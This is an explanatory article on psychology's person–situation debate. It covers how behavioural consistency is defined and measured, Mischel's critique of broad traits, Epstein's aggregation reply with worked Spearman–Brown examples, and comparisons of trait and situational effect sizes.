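# The person–situation debate and whether social roles keep people's behaviour consistent

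## What the debate is about and how consistency is measured

The person–situation debate is an almost century-old dispute in psychology over how similarly a person behaves from one situation to another, and whether that similarity comes from something lasting in the person or from the surroundings. The dispute is partly about facts, but a good part of it arises because the two sides have used the word "consistent" to mean different things and have measured consistency in different ways.

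Nadia, a hospital pharmacist, might reach the morning handover on time every day but keep her friends waiting at a restaurant nearly every week. In one sense she is inconsistent, but she is late for dinner so reliably that her friends order without her. She may also be less late than anyone else at the table, which would make her the most punctual of the group in both places. Or perhaps she is on time only where other people cannot start without her, in which case her behaviour follows a regular rule. In *People Are Inconsistent*, a section of a W. W. Norton textbook, the personality psychologist David Funder describes a similar case of someone who is conscientious at work and sloppy at home, and he remarks that one sees this kind of thing all the time.

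A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as honesty or sociability. Psychologists have used the term in two different senses, which Krahé (1992) distinguishes in *Personality and Social Psychology*. On the "summary" view, calling Nadia "punctual" only sums up what she has done so far. On the "dispositional" view, the word refers to a latent tendency that makes her arrive on time when a situation activates it. If the hospital docks her pay for lateness, her punctuality at work still counts as a trait on the summary view, but it may not on the dispositional view.

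*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) defines a situation as circumstances outside the person, often including other people, that an observer could measure and that the person also perceives and interprets. The same conference room may be a threat to one employee and an opportunity to another. Whether those two employees are in the same situation depends on whether researchers go by what an observer could measure or by how each employee interprets the room, and studies differ on this.

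A social role is a position, such as parent, nurse or judge, together with the conduct that others expect and enforce. A role usually covers several situations. Nadia is a pharmacist, for example, and her colleagues expect her to be careful at the handover, at the counter and on the telephone to a ward. Roles matter to the debate because they can make someone behave consistently across situations even if she has no general tendency to behave that way.

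### Four meanings of consistency

The strictest meaning of consistency is doing the same thing in every situation, which Krahé calls absolute consistency. Situationists, who hold that differences between situations explain behaviour better than differences in broad traits, have aimed most of their criticism at this kind of consistency. Hardly anybody defends it, and Krahé cites two trait researchers who call it a straw man.

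Trait researchers usually claim that people keep their rank relative to others when the situation changes, which is called cross-situational consistency. Funder uses talking as an example in W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at the motor vehicle office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue too. Invented talking times for Nadia and three colleagues, measured once at work and once at dinner, illustrate the same point.

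| | Minutes late for the handover | Minutes late for dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0 | 10 |
| Omar | 2 | 15 |
| Petra | 4 | 25 |
| Luis | 6 | 40 |

All four arrive later for dinner, Luis by more than half an hour, but their order stays the same. They are therefore perfectly consistent when measured by rank, though none of them meets the standard of doing the same thing everywhere.

Ranks also have a weakness, which Krahé points out with a hypothetical group of four. A person's rank depends on the rest of the group, so it can be a poor guide to whether that person has changed. Suppose that Omar is 2 minutes late for both work and dinner and Petra is 4 minutes late for both, while Nadia arrives 30 minutes late for dinner and Luis arrives on time. The order for dinner is nearly the reverse of the order for work, so a researcher looking only at the order would report that the group is inconsistent,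 even though Omar's and Petra's lateness has not changed.

Temporal stability means keeping one's rank when the same type of situation recurs, such as from last month's handovers to this month's. The evidence for it has been much less controversial. Krahé reports correlations of about .70 and above (the next part explains the figure) over intervals of up to thirty years. These come mostly from people's ratings of themselves or others, though, and a steady opinion of a person is not quite the same as steady conduct. When Walter Mischel and Philip Peake studied friendly and conscientious behaviour in 1982, they found high stability where the same or similar situations recurred and little consistency across different ones. Over long periods, a tendency may also change its form. An aggressive child hits other children and breaks their toys, but it would make little sense to look for the same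 acts in the adult.

The remaining meaning of consistency is a stable if–then pattern, in which a person behaves one way in one type of situation and another way in another. Nadia shows such a pattern if she is punctual only when others depend on her. Krahé calls this coherence. The person's behaviour can change by any amount, as long as the changes follow a rule particular to her. To establish coherence, a researcher needs to know how the person tends to react to a kind of situation and whether she sees the present situation as one of that kind, and also needs a theory connecting the two. The rule must also predict her behaviour on new occasions, because almost any record of behaviour will fit some rule made up afterwards.

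### The correlation coefficient

Researchers measure both kinds of rank consistency with the correlation coefficient, written *r*. For each person, take the distance from the group's average in one situation and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group is spread. Do the same for the other situation. Multiply the two results for each person, and average the products over the group:

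*r* = average of (standardised score in situation 1 × standardised score in situation 2)

If people above the average in one place are also above it in the other, the products are mostly positive and *r* approaches +1; if they are below it in the other, *r* approaches −1. When *r* is near 0, a person's score in one place is little or no help in predicting their score in the other, at least with a straight line. In the table, *r* is .98 rather than 1 because people are in the same order in both columns but the gaps between them differ. In the altered example, with Nadia half an hour late, *r* is about −.8.

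A high correlation does not show that situations have little effect on behaviour. The calculation uses how far each person is from the average in each situation, so if everyone arrived at dinner twenty minutes later, *r* would stay at .98.

Much of the debate is about correlations of around .30, roughly the upper limit that Mischel put on how well trait measures predict behaviour in his 1968 book. Two common ways of interpreting such a correlation give very different impressions.

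One way to interpret a correlation, *r*, is to square it. The result, *r*², is the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. For a correlation of .30, this is .09, or 9%. Mischel used this reading when he wrote that such a correlation "accounts for less than 10 percent of the relevant variance". Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that squaring misleads. In an example they take from an earlier author, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel correlates .447 with the payoff and the dime .894, which correctly reflects that the dime is worth twice as much. Squaring gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime look four times as important. Both men are long-standing defenders of trait research, but that does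 not affect the arithmetic. They prefer to compare *r* with familiar relationships, such as those between antihistamines and relief from sneezing (about .11), a place's elevation and its average temperature (−.34), and height and weight among American adults (.44).

The other translation is the binomial effect-size display, which Rosenthal and Donald Rubin introduced in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982). It turns a correlation into two success rates. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD) to Present the Magnitude*, give the formula as .50 + *r*/2 for one group and .50 − *r*/2 for the other. A correlation of .30 becomes 65% against 35%, which sounds much more useful than 9%. If lateness at work and at dinner correlated at .30, 65 of every 100 people in the more punctual half at work would also be in the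 more punctual half at dinner, compared with 35 of every 100 in the less punctual half. With no correlation, both figures would be 50.

The main objection to the display is that it sets every base rate at 50%, whatever the real rates are. Thompson and Schumacker (1997), in *An Evaluation of Rosenthal and Rubin's Binomial Effect Size Display*, criticise the distortion this causes when the real rates differ. If one person in ten misses a flight in a given year, a correlation of .30 between being in the less punctual half at work and missing a flight means rates of 19% and 1%, far from the display's 65% and 35%. According to Randolph and Edmondson, Rosenthal himself conceded that raw proportions or relative risks are better in very lopsided cases. The display also suits minutes of lateness poorly, because they are not a yes-or-no outcome. If lateness in both places follows a bell curve and each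 is split at its middle, .30 puts about 60 of the 100 people on the expected side, rather than 65. The display therefore makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it is, while squaring makes it look weaker. Either way, .30 helps only modestly in guessing how late one person will be on one evening.

### Splitting behaviour into parts

A correlation gives only one number for a whole group. To see where that number comes from, one can write each piece of observed behaviour as a sum:

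behaviour = *M* + *P* + *S* + *PS* + *E*

*M* is the average over all people and all situations. *P*, the person part, is how far this person's own average lies above or below *M*. *S*, the situation part, is how far the situation's average over all people lies above or below *M*. *PS*, the person-by-situation part, is how this person's behaviour in this situation regularly differs from what we would expect from *P* and *S*. *E* is noise from measurement error and chance events on a single occasion.

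Luis, for instance, was 40 minutes late to dinner. The average of all eight figures in the table is 12.75 minutes. Luis's average is 10.25 minutes above that, and the average for dinner is 9.75 above it. These add up to 32.75, which leaves 7.25 minutes unexplained. Maybe Luis is especially careless about dinners, or maybe his bus broke down. Separating *PS* from *E* would require timing him at more dinners, because the table has only one observation per person and situation. Many published figures for the person-by-situation part contain some noise for this reason.

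The split also shows why temporal stability tends to exceed cross-situational consistency. Call the variance of each part V, and assume that the parts are unrelated to one another and that people are equally spread out in every situation. Two different situations then have only the person part in common, while two occasions of the same situation share the person-by-situation part as well:

*r* across situations = V(*P*) / [V(*P*) + V(*PS*) + V(*E*)]

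*r* when a situation recurs = [V(*P*) + V(*PS*)] / [V(*P*) + V(*PS*) + V(*E*)]

If the three variances are 3, 3 and 4, the correlation is .30 across situations and .60 on recurrence, which is close to the pattern Mischel and Peake found. V(*S*) appears in neither line, for the reason given above about the twenty minutes. The .30 is already a share of variance and doesn't need squaring. It means that 30% of the differences between people at dinner come from a lasting person part, although a single observation at work would predict only 9% of them. Both statements are true, but people have argued as if one contradicted the other.

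*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) reviews studies that estimated the size of each part. In the earliest, from the 1960s, Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt asked people how anxious they would be in particular situations, such as giving a speech or receiving a summons from the police. Across 22 samples, the person-by-situation part accounted for 17% of the variance, the person part for 8% and the situation part for 7%, with the rest outside all three. In another study, people played a war video game with three teammates in turn, and the teammates counted as the "situations". The player accounted for 63% of the variance in objectively scored performance, and the particular pairing of player and teammate for 35%. When the players rated their own performance, these shares were 23% and 74%. The shares therefore depend on the behaviour, who measures it and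 which situations the researcher includes, since a set of nearly identical situations will produce a small situation part.

### A short timeline

- **1928.** Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May publish tests of cheating, lying and stealing on more than 10,000 schoolchildren and conclude that deceit depends mainly on the situation.
- **1937.** Gordon Allport defends traits and argues that group correlations of this kind cannot settle whether an individual child is consistent.
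- **1968.** Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* attacks the evidence for broad traits, and the situationist position gains ground.
- **1970s.** Interactionists hold that behaviour depends on how a particular person responds to particular situations. In 1979 the trait researcher Seymour Epstein defends traits with averages taken over many occasions.
- **1980s.** The controversy calms down, in Krahé's account, after almost sixty years.
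- **1995.** Mischel and Yuichi Shoda build a theory of personality around if–then signatures.
- **Around 2000.** The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris turn situationism against virtue ethics.
- **2004.** William Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, declares both sides right, the situationists about momentary behaviour and the trait researchers about long-run trends.
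- **2026.** Bauditz and colleagues treat personality as a system in which person and situation act on each other, and try to separate the situations people meet from the way they interpret them.

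## Mischel's case against broad traits

Much of the evidence behind Mischel's 1968 book had been in print for almost forty years. In two studies from the late 1920s, researchers looked for lasting differences in honesty and sociability among American children. Both studies found that children's behaviour in one situation poorly predicted their behaviour in another.

### Cheating at school and talking at camp

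Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May wanted to know whether some children are honest in general and others dishonest. As Krahé describes it, they gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and lie, apparently with no risk of being caught, and secretly recorded what each child did. The children had chances to steal money, for example, at a party, during play and in the classroom. In one kind of cheating test, the researchers collected the children's answers, copied them, and returned the originals for the children to mark. They then compared the originals with the copies to find any answers the children had improved.

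The correlations between the different measures ran from −.003 to .312, and later writers usually give the average as about .23. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .23 means that, of two children picked at random, the one who was more honest on one test has about a 57% chance of being more honest on another, compared with 50% by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded that deceit depends mainly on the situation, and they urged psychologists to look for the features of situations that encourage or suppress it.

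Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study followed far fewer children in more detail. He collected daily records of 51 boys' behaviour in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much of the time each boy talked at table and worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about .14, and the most common value was zero. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the result shocked Newcomb and ultimately led him to become a social psychologist. The study's title calls the children "problem boys", so they may not have been typical.

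Gordon Allport, the leading trait theorist of the time, thought that Hartshorne and May had asked the wrong question. They had treated lying and stealing as signs of one trait, but the children might not have seen the two as related. In Krahé's illustration, a child lies to escape punishment but never steals from classmates, because she has plenty of pocket money. Her conduct makes sense and may be the same every month, yet it lowers the correlation between lying and stealing. The low correlations therefore show that the children had little consistency by the researchers' definition of dishonesty, but each child could still be consistent in her own way.

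This is a good objection to calling the children inconsistent, but it does not show that honesty is a broad trait. If lying and stealing go together for some children and not for others, "honest" is a poor description of children in general. Mischel later used Allport's point to support his own case, writing in 1979 that people organise their conduct by the similarities they see between situations, not by the categories of trait psychologists.

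### The argument of 1968

Mischel opens *Personality and Assessment* by complaining that psychologists use the word "trait" in several ways. Besides the summary and dispositional senses described earlier, he mentions traits that psychologists invent as convenient explanations, without claiming that they exist inside the person. He most criticises psychologists who, like Allport, believe that traits do exist inside people and cause their behaviour, especially when they also assume that these effects are fairly general.

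A trait psychologist infers a trait from behaviour and then uses the trait to explain that behaviour, which risks circularity. If our only evidence that Nadia, the pharmacist, is punctual is that she arrives on time for the handover, we cannot use her punctuality to explain why she arrives on time. The trait has to help with something else, such as predicting when she will arrive for dinner. Mischel therefore asks what each personality construct adds to the analysis, prediction and modification of behaviour.

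Mischel puts the same question to psychodynamic theories, which descend from Freud. They interpret behaviour very differently from trait theories. A trait researcher counts submissive acts and infers a stronger trait of submissiveness from a higher count, while a psychodynamic clinician may take the same acts as a sign of hidden aggression. But both assume an underlying personality that stays much the same whatever the situation, and psychodynamic researchers and clinicians treat the situation as a nuisance to control for in their studies and assessments.

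Mischel's example is a boy whose mother brings him to a clinic because he is demanding, unruly and stubborn. A Freudian might suspect weak ego strength, and a follower of Alfred Adler might suspect sibling rivalry. A behaviourist would first ask exactly what the boy does, and then what in his present life triggers it and keeps it going. A clinician who thinks the cause is inside the boy may try to predict delinquency from his "ego strength" without finding out when he misbehaves.

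The middle of the book reviews the evidence area by area. In studies of moral conduct, dependency, aggression, rigidity and several other supposed traits, Mischel repeatedly found low correlations between what people did in one situation and what they did in another. He also found that people's answers on personality questionnaires usually correlated only .20 to .30 with almost anything measured by other means. He disparagingly called this the "personality coefficient". In the comparison of two people used above, a correlation of that size means picking the right one 56 to 60% of the time.

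The two kinds of low correlation are easy to confuse. Hartshorne and May compared people's conduct in one situation with their conduct in another, while the personality coefficient compares questionnaire scores with something outside the questionnaire. A questionnaire might predict badly because people describe themselves inaccurately, even if their conduct were perfectly consistent. Mischel's case was strong partly because both kinds of correlation were low.

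Mischel made an exception for intelligence and for some cognitive styles, which are characteristic ways of perceiving and solving problems. People who do well on one intellectual task tend to do well on others. This exception supports his argument because it shows that tests and correlations can detect consistency where it is strong.

Trait researchers had evidence of much greater consistency, but most of it came from a different kind of data. Krahé uses a distinction that Jack Block used in 1977 between observers' ratings, self-reports, and behaviour recorded in standard tests or laboratories. Ratings by observers such as friends, teachers and clinicians give convincing evidence of consistency, but recorded behaviour gives erratic results, "sometimes positive but often not" in Block's words. Situationists preferred recorded behaviour, arguing that raters may see order that is not in the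 behaviour itself. Even Seymour Epstein, one of the main defenders of traits, granted that self-reports might show only that people's beliefs about themselves are steady.

Records of behaviour can also be unreliable. Dan Olweus, who studied aggression, pointed out in 1980 that most researchers using such records had never checked whether a person would score the same on a second occasion. If the scores were mostly noise, they could not correlate strongly with anything, and the low correlations would be no evidence against traits. Many personality psychologists adopted this explanation. They treated variation between situations as error and averaged it out, which became the basis of the main reply to Mischel.

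Researchers since Hartshorne and May had assumed that someone with more of a trait would show more of the corresponding behaviour, relative to other people, in many kinds of situation. Mischel argued that there is no reason to expect this unless the situations mean the same thing to the person. A library and a party call for different conduct, and someone who can tell them apart will get on better. On this view, a high cross-situational correlation could even be a bad sign. Krahé cites a 1987 study by Jack Wright and Mischel in which emotionally disturbed boys were more consistently aggressive or withdrawn in situations that demanded a lot of thought and self-control than in easier ones. This fits the idea that people fall back on one response when they cannot cope, but a study of disturbed boys under strain does not show that consistency is unhealthy in people generally.

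### What Mischel did not claim

Years later, a student told Mischel that a state licensing examination in psychology had asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, and that the correct answer was Mischel. R. Michael Furr's encyclopedia entry *Person-Situation Debate* lists three positions that situationists took, or that opponents accused them of taking: that the trait approach is too simple, that traits do not exist, and that personality itself does not exist. Mischel's own conclusion in 1968 was closest to the first and mildest of these. He called global traits "excessively crude, gross units" for describing people who constantly discriminate between situations. He also complained that trait descriptions miss what is rich and unique in individual lives, which suggests that he did believe in personality.

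Mischel did not claim that people behave at random or that they are all alike. In 2004 he readily accepted that some people are, on the whole, more sociable or more punctual than others, and that knowing this is useful for many purposes. He also thought the long debate over whether persons or situations account for more of the variance was futile, and he blamed both sides for it.

Mischel was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In his 1968 book he wrote much more about what is wrong with traits than about what should replace them, and he later conceded that the alternatives were only beginning to emerge. When he did propose an alternative, he looked for order in rules that "relate environmental changes to behavior changes" (quoted by Krahé). Someone who read that in 1968 could reasonably conclude that he was explaining behaviour by the environment rather than the person. He published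 his account of stable processes inside the person five years later.

Other situationists did hold stronger views. According to Krahé, they commonly assumed that differences between people in the same situation are mostly measurement error, and that experiments are the best way to study behaviour. Kenneth Bowers objected in 1973 that experiments favour the situationist from the start. Experimenters assign people to conditions at random so that individual differences cancel out, and they count the experiment as a success if behaviour differs between conditions. This can show that a situation matters, but not that traits don't. Bowers's objection does not apply to the studies by Hartshorne and May and by Newcomb, which followed the same children from one situation to another, and these support Mischel's case better than any experiment.

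### Conscientiousness at college

In their 1982 study, Mischel and Philip Peake partly answered both Allport and Olweus. They observed students at Carleton College, in the American Midwest, focusing mainly on conscientiousness and secondarily on friendliness. To avoid imposing their own idea of conscientiousness, they first asked undergraduates at the college which behaviours and settings were relevant to it. The resulting measures covered conduct in the classroom, the dormitory and the library, such as attending classes, handing in work on time and keeping one's room tidy. Observers then recorded each behaviour repeatedly over the semester, so the researchers could check whether a student scored the same on different occasions.

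Even after Mischel and Peake combined repeated observations of each behaviour, the mean correlation between different measures of conscientiousness was only about .13. The mean correlation between the same behaviour on different occasions was about .65. At these correlations, a student who is tidier than another this month has roughly a 73% chance of being the tidier one next month, but only a 54% chance of being the more punctual with assignments.

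Under the formulas given earlier for splitting behaviour into parts, these two correlations imply that about 13% of the differences between students within a situation come from a general tendency to be conscientious, 52% from tendencies tied to the particular situation, and 35% from noise. The calculation is rough because it treats every pair of situations as equally different, but it shows why unreliable measurement cannot be the whole explanation. Even without noise, the correlation across situations would be only .13/.65, or .20, because most of what is stable about these students belongs to particular situations.

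Allport could still object that undergraduates who agree on a list may not see the situations on it the same way. A student may regard attending class as a duty but a tidy room as a matter of taste, so her untidiness does not make her less conscientious by her own standards. Asking students for the list makes it less arbitrary, but the same list still applies to all of them. The study also covered a few dozen students at one selective college, who may well differ less in conscientiousness than people in general, and a narrow range tends to lower correlations.

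Mischel and Peake's results led them to propose that psychologists stop looking for consistency across situations and understand consistency in personality only as stability over time. Mischel soon moved from this position to the idea that the way a person's behaviour varies between situations is itself stable.

### Why people seem so consistent

Most people would find a correlation of .13 hard to believe. We think of our friends as kind, lazy or reliable, and these judgements seem to serve us quite well. Krahé calls this clash between intuition and research the consistency paradox, and notes that even personality psychologists tend to keep trusting their intuitions.

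The situationist explanation is that observers overestimate the trait. In 1977 the social psychologist Lee Ross gave the name "fundamental attribution error" to the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their dispositions and give too little weight to the situation. In the classic demonstration, published in 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and told some of them that the writer had no choice of side. These students still thought that those who wrote for Castro were more favourable to him than those who wrote against him.

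Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz then ran a quiz game in which the situation being studied was a social role. They openly assigned students at random to be questioner or contestant, and had the questioners write difficult questions from their own knowledge. The contestants missed most of them. Both the contestants and people who watched the game rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, although any contestant could have stumped a partner in the same way if their roles had been reversed.

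Observers also see only a small, unrepresentative sample of what a person does. Nadia's colleagues know her from the handover and her friends know her from restaurants. Each group sees a stable Nadia and may suppose that she is like that everywhere. A strict manager may never see his staff relaxed because they don't relax around him. Mischel remarked that regular surroundings yield regular behaviour, so an observer who always meets someone in the same surroundings will correctly see her behave consistently. Memory probably makes people seem even more consistent. Newcomb reported in 1931 that related behaviours correlated much more strongly in observers' retrospective ratings of the boys at the camp than in the daily records.

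Inferring a disposition from behaviour under pressure may not always be an error. Suppose that half of all students favour Castro, and that when told to write in his favour, 60% of his supporters but only 40% of his opponents produce a convincing essay. A reader of a convincing essay should then raise the chance that its writer is a supporter from 50% to 60%. Some inference from the essay is therefore correct, and readers make an error only if they infer too much. Jones and Harris did not establish how much inference would have been justified. Inferring a disposition is harder to excuse in the quiz game, because random assignment means that the questioners as a group should have been no more knowledgeable than the contestants.

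A related claim, which many textbooks had treated as settled, is that people explain their own conduct by the situation and other people's by their dispositions. In *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, Bertram Malle (2006) combined 173 published studies and found that the average difference between how people explained their own conduct and other people's was close to zero. This is strong evidence against the idea that observers are especially prone to overlook other people's situations. But people may still overrate dispositions in general, since they could do so equally for themselves and for others.

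There is also evidence that the impression of consistency has a real basis. Krahé cites several studies in which people's descriptions of themselves agreed with other people's descriptions of them. This would be surprising if observers simply made traits up, although two people can agree because they share the same limited view. Mischel and Peake's data are stronger evidence. Students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were more stable over time within the same kind of situation, but their view of themselves was unrelated to how much they varied from one kind of situation to another. They seem to have noticed a real stability over time and described it with a word that also implies consistency across situations.

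In *The Psychometrics of Everyday Life*, Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett (1986) tested how much people overestimate the consistency of behaviour by comparing their guesses with correlations from actual studies. They asked, for instance, how likely it is that the friendlier of two people on one occasion will also be the friendlier on another. For social traits such as friendliness and honesty, people's answers implied a far higher correlation than researchers have found. Their answers were much closer for abilities, including the intellectual ones that Mischel had exempted from his critique.

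## The trait reply: averages are stable

The main reply to Mischel came from Seymour Epstein, who agreed that one act is a poor predictor of the next but denied that this counts against traits. A trait is a tendency that shows over many occasions. According to the W. W. Norton textbook, someone choosing a roommate or an employee wants to know how that person will act in general, across the situations that matter. Epstein therefore turned to aggregation, averaging many observations of a person so that the peculiarities of single occasions cancel out.

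### Epstein's daily records

Epstein already had suitable data when he joined the debate. For a study of everyday emotions, participants had recorded their most satisfying and most unpleasant emotional experiences daily for 30 days. In *Lo que he aprendido tras 40 años de investigación en personalidad*, the Spanish translation of a 1997 memoir, Epstein (2002) recalls thinking that each day's record was like a single question on a test. Nobody expects one question to measure a student's ability well. He correlated day 1 with day 2, then the average of days 1 and 3 with the average of days 2 and 4, and kept adding days until he was comparing the average of all the odd days with the average of all the even days.

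Krahé reports that for six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, the average correlation was .36 between the first two days and .88 between the averages for odd and even days. Between the first two days, the correlation was −.04 for self-punishment and .81 for discharging tension. After averaging, most correlations were between .70 and .90, so much of the original difference between measures must have been due to chance.

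People's reports of their own emotions are weak evidence of how they behave, but Epstein's 1979 paper included three more studies. In one, an acquaintance recorded each participant's impulsive and sociable behaviour for 14 days. Another used objective measures over 12 days, ranging from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor. In both, averages over more days were more stable. In the last study, records averaged over 14 days correlated substantially with scores on standard personality questionnaires.

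*Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* draws on objective records on a much larger scale, covering 28,692 days of smartphone use by 780 people. It reports that two days from the same person were far more alike than two days from different people. Based on how often a person opened each app, a statistical model trained on six days per person picked the right user in 35.8% of cases. Guessing would succeed about once in 780 tries.

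These results are strong evidence of temporal stability but much weaker evidence of cross-situational consistency. Epstein's odd and even days came from the same month of each participant's life. If a participant shared a room with someone who made her miserable, she would be miserable on both sets of days, which would raise the correlation whether or not she was miserable elsewhere. The smartphone users likewise kept the same phone and weekly routine. Averaging also worked better for some people than for others. When Epstein calculated the stability of pleasant emotions separately for each participant, the values ranged from .13 to .95.

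### The arithmetic of averaging

Test designers have long used the Spearman–Brown formula to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. If single observations correlate *r* with one another, the average of *n* observations correlates with the average of another *n* at

*R* = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With Epstein's .36 for single days and 15 days in each half of the month, the formula gives .89. He found .88.

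The formula follows from splitting behaviour into parts, as in the first section. Suppose a researcher observes each person once in each of *n* situations. The person part is the same every time, so averaging leaves its variance, V(*P*), unchanged. The person-by-situation part and the noise raise some observations and lower others, so their combined variance shrinks to [V(*PS*) + V(*E*)]/*n*. If the total variance of a single observation is 1, then V(*P*) equals *r*, and the variance of the average is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. Two such averages share only the person part, so their covariance is *r*. Dividing *r* by the variance of the average gives the formula.

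Newcomb's boys at summer camp are a hard case for trait researchers, since their behaviour in one situation correlated only about .14 with their behaviour in another. For averages over 21 situations,

*R* = (21 × .14) / (1 + 20 × .14) = 2.94 / 3.80 = .77

So if Newcomb had watched the boys in another 21 situations of the same sort, their averages across the two sets should have correlated at about .77. Assuming bell-shaped scores, if two boys were picked at random, the one with the higher average in the first set would also have the higher average in the second about 78% of the time. For scores from two single situations, the figure is 54%.

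But the average is much less use for predicting what a boy will do next. Its correlation with one act in one new situation is

√(*r* × *R*) = √(.14 × .77) = .33

Averaging removes chance influences from the predictor, but they still affect the new act, which also depends on how this boy responds to this particular situation. Even an average over infinitely many situations could not correlate with a single new act above √.14, or about .37.

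| Situations averaged | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .14 | .14 |
| 5 | .45 | .25 |
| 10 | .62 | .29 |
| 21 | .77 | .33 |
| 100 | .94 | .36 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .37 |

Both sides can therefore be right about the same boys. If the camp does not change, its director can expect much the same boys to be the most talkative next summer. But a boy's average is little help in predicting whether he will talk at lunch on Thursday. Epstein held that behaviour is highly specific in single acts and general in averages. He was annoyed when critics accused him of ignoring situations, since their influence was his reason for averaging.

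The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Newcomb's 21 situations and the next 21 are like random draws from one pool. The most common correlation in his data was zero, so the average of .14 probably combines some pairs of situations that go together with many that do not. A boy's average at camp should predict his average over more camp situations, but the formula gives no reason to expect it to predict his average at school or at home, because those situations were not in the pool. Consistency also depends on the kind of behaviour. The W. W. Norton textbook notes that gesturing and loudness of speech tend to be consistent across situations, while goal-directed behaviour, such as trying to impress someone, depends more on the situation.

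Thomas Monson and colleagues raised a related objection in 1982, which Krahé reports. A larger set of acts is more likely to include at least one that a trait predicts well. They showed that once a set includes such an act, adding more acts need not improve the prediction. They concluded that researchers would do better to find out when single acts are predictable. Their objection is a fair reason not to attribute every rise in a correlation to a broad trait, but it does not explain why Epstein's figures follow the formula so closely.

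### Questionnaires and the .30 ceiling

Averaging also changes how to interpret Mischel's "personality coefficient", the correlation of .20 to .30 between questionnaires and behaviour. Suppose a questionnaire correlates .20 with any single act and the acts correlate .14 with one another. The same questionnaire's correlation with the average of 21 acts is then .20 divided by the standard deviation of that average, or about .47. Epstein concluded that the coefficient had been low because researchers were testing sound trait measures against unreliable single acts.

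David Buss and Kenneth Craik found a similar jump in a 1980 study of dominance. They collected 100 examples of dominant acts and had 79 judges rate how typical each one was. Two standard dominance scales correlated only around .10 to .20 with single acts, but between .31 and .67 with a total over the 25 most typical acts. The correlations fell steadily for less typical acts. But participants reported from memory how often they had done these things, and people who think of themselves as dominant may remember more dominant acts. A study using observers would be more convincing.

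Epstein also questioned Mischel's exemption of intelligence from his critique. The average correlation between single items on most intelligence tests is also below .30. Intelligence scores are reliable and predict many things because the tests add up many items. Psychologists had compared these scores with single acts of honesty or friendliness, which gave intelligence a large advantage regardless of any real difference between the traits.

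### How large are the effects of situations?

Many situationists inferred from weak trait correlations that situations must be more important. In 1983 Funder and Ozer pointed out that this inference requires measuring the effects of situations on the same scale. Experimenters usually report a difference between groups, but they can convert it to a correlation by scoring one condition 0 and the other 1, and correlating those scores with what people did.

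Funder and Ozer did this for some famous experiments in social psychology. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had paid students to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. John Darley had studied what stops people helping, in one experiment with Bibb Latané and another with Daniel Batson. Stanley Milgram had ordered volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. The values come from the W. W. Norton textbook.

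| Experiment | Feature of the situation | Behaviour | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger and Carlsmith | Larger payment | Change of attitude towards the task | −.36 |
| Darley and Batson | More of a hurry | Helping | −.39 |
| Darley and Latané | More bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| Milgram | Victim further away | Obedience | .42 |
| Milgram | Authority closer | Obedience | .36 |

By 1980 Richard Nisbett had raised the supposed upper limit on correlations between traits and behaviour from .30 to .40. The well-known effects of bystanders and hurry on helping are about that large, so if a correlation of .40 makes traits unimportant, it makes these situational factors unimportant too.

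The comparison does not show that traits and situations are equally powerful, because an experiment's effect size depends on how extreme its conditions are. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4), where *d* is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. If every ten minutes of lateness made people walk faster by 0.4 standard deviations, an experimenter who compared people who were on time with people ten minutes late would get a correlation of .20. If the second group were forty minutes late, the correlation would be .62, even though each minute had the same effect.

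In Milgram's experiments, for example, the effect of the situation is moderate or large depending on which two conditions one compares. The correlation of .42 comes from comparing obedience at different distances from the victim, and an experimenter gave orders in all of those conditions. When Milgram let 40 people choose the shock level themselves, only one went to the maximum, compared with 26 of 40 in a standard version with orders. That difference gives a correlation of about .66.

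Correlations for traits also depend on how varied the sample is and on the setting. Monson and colleagues found that introversion and extraversion predicted behaviour better when the situation put little pressure on people to act either way. Comparing a single number for traits with a single number for situations therefore can't settle which is stronger.

Trait researchers often cite a 2003 review by Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota for a more typical effect size than those from famous experiments. The review combined meta-analyses from about a century of social psychology and found an average effect of *r* = .21 (SD = .15). The W. W. Norton textbook treats this as the typical size of a situational effect. That slightly favours the trait side, because the review also includes findings that don't come from experimenters changing a situation, such as that women smile more than men (.23) and that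 married people are more satisfied with life (.14). The review still gives good reason to doubt that situational effects are usually much larger than .30.

One should also expect small correlations if behaviour has many causes. If ten independent causes of equal strength completely determined an act, each would correlate with it at only √(1/10), or .32. In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) uses this kind of argument to defend traits, and Gotz (2021) extends it to psychological causes in general. The argument explains why a real cause may have a small correlation with behaviour, but it cannot show that any particular small correlation comes from a real cause.

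### What traits predict over a lifetime

Important life outcomes often result from many acts. Nadia is unlikely to lose her job at the hospital for arriving late once, but she might if she does it a hundred times. If averages are stable, traits should help predict such outcomes better than they predict single acts. Funder regards the evidence that they do as one of the best replies to Mischel.

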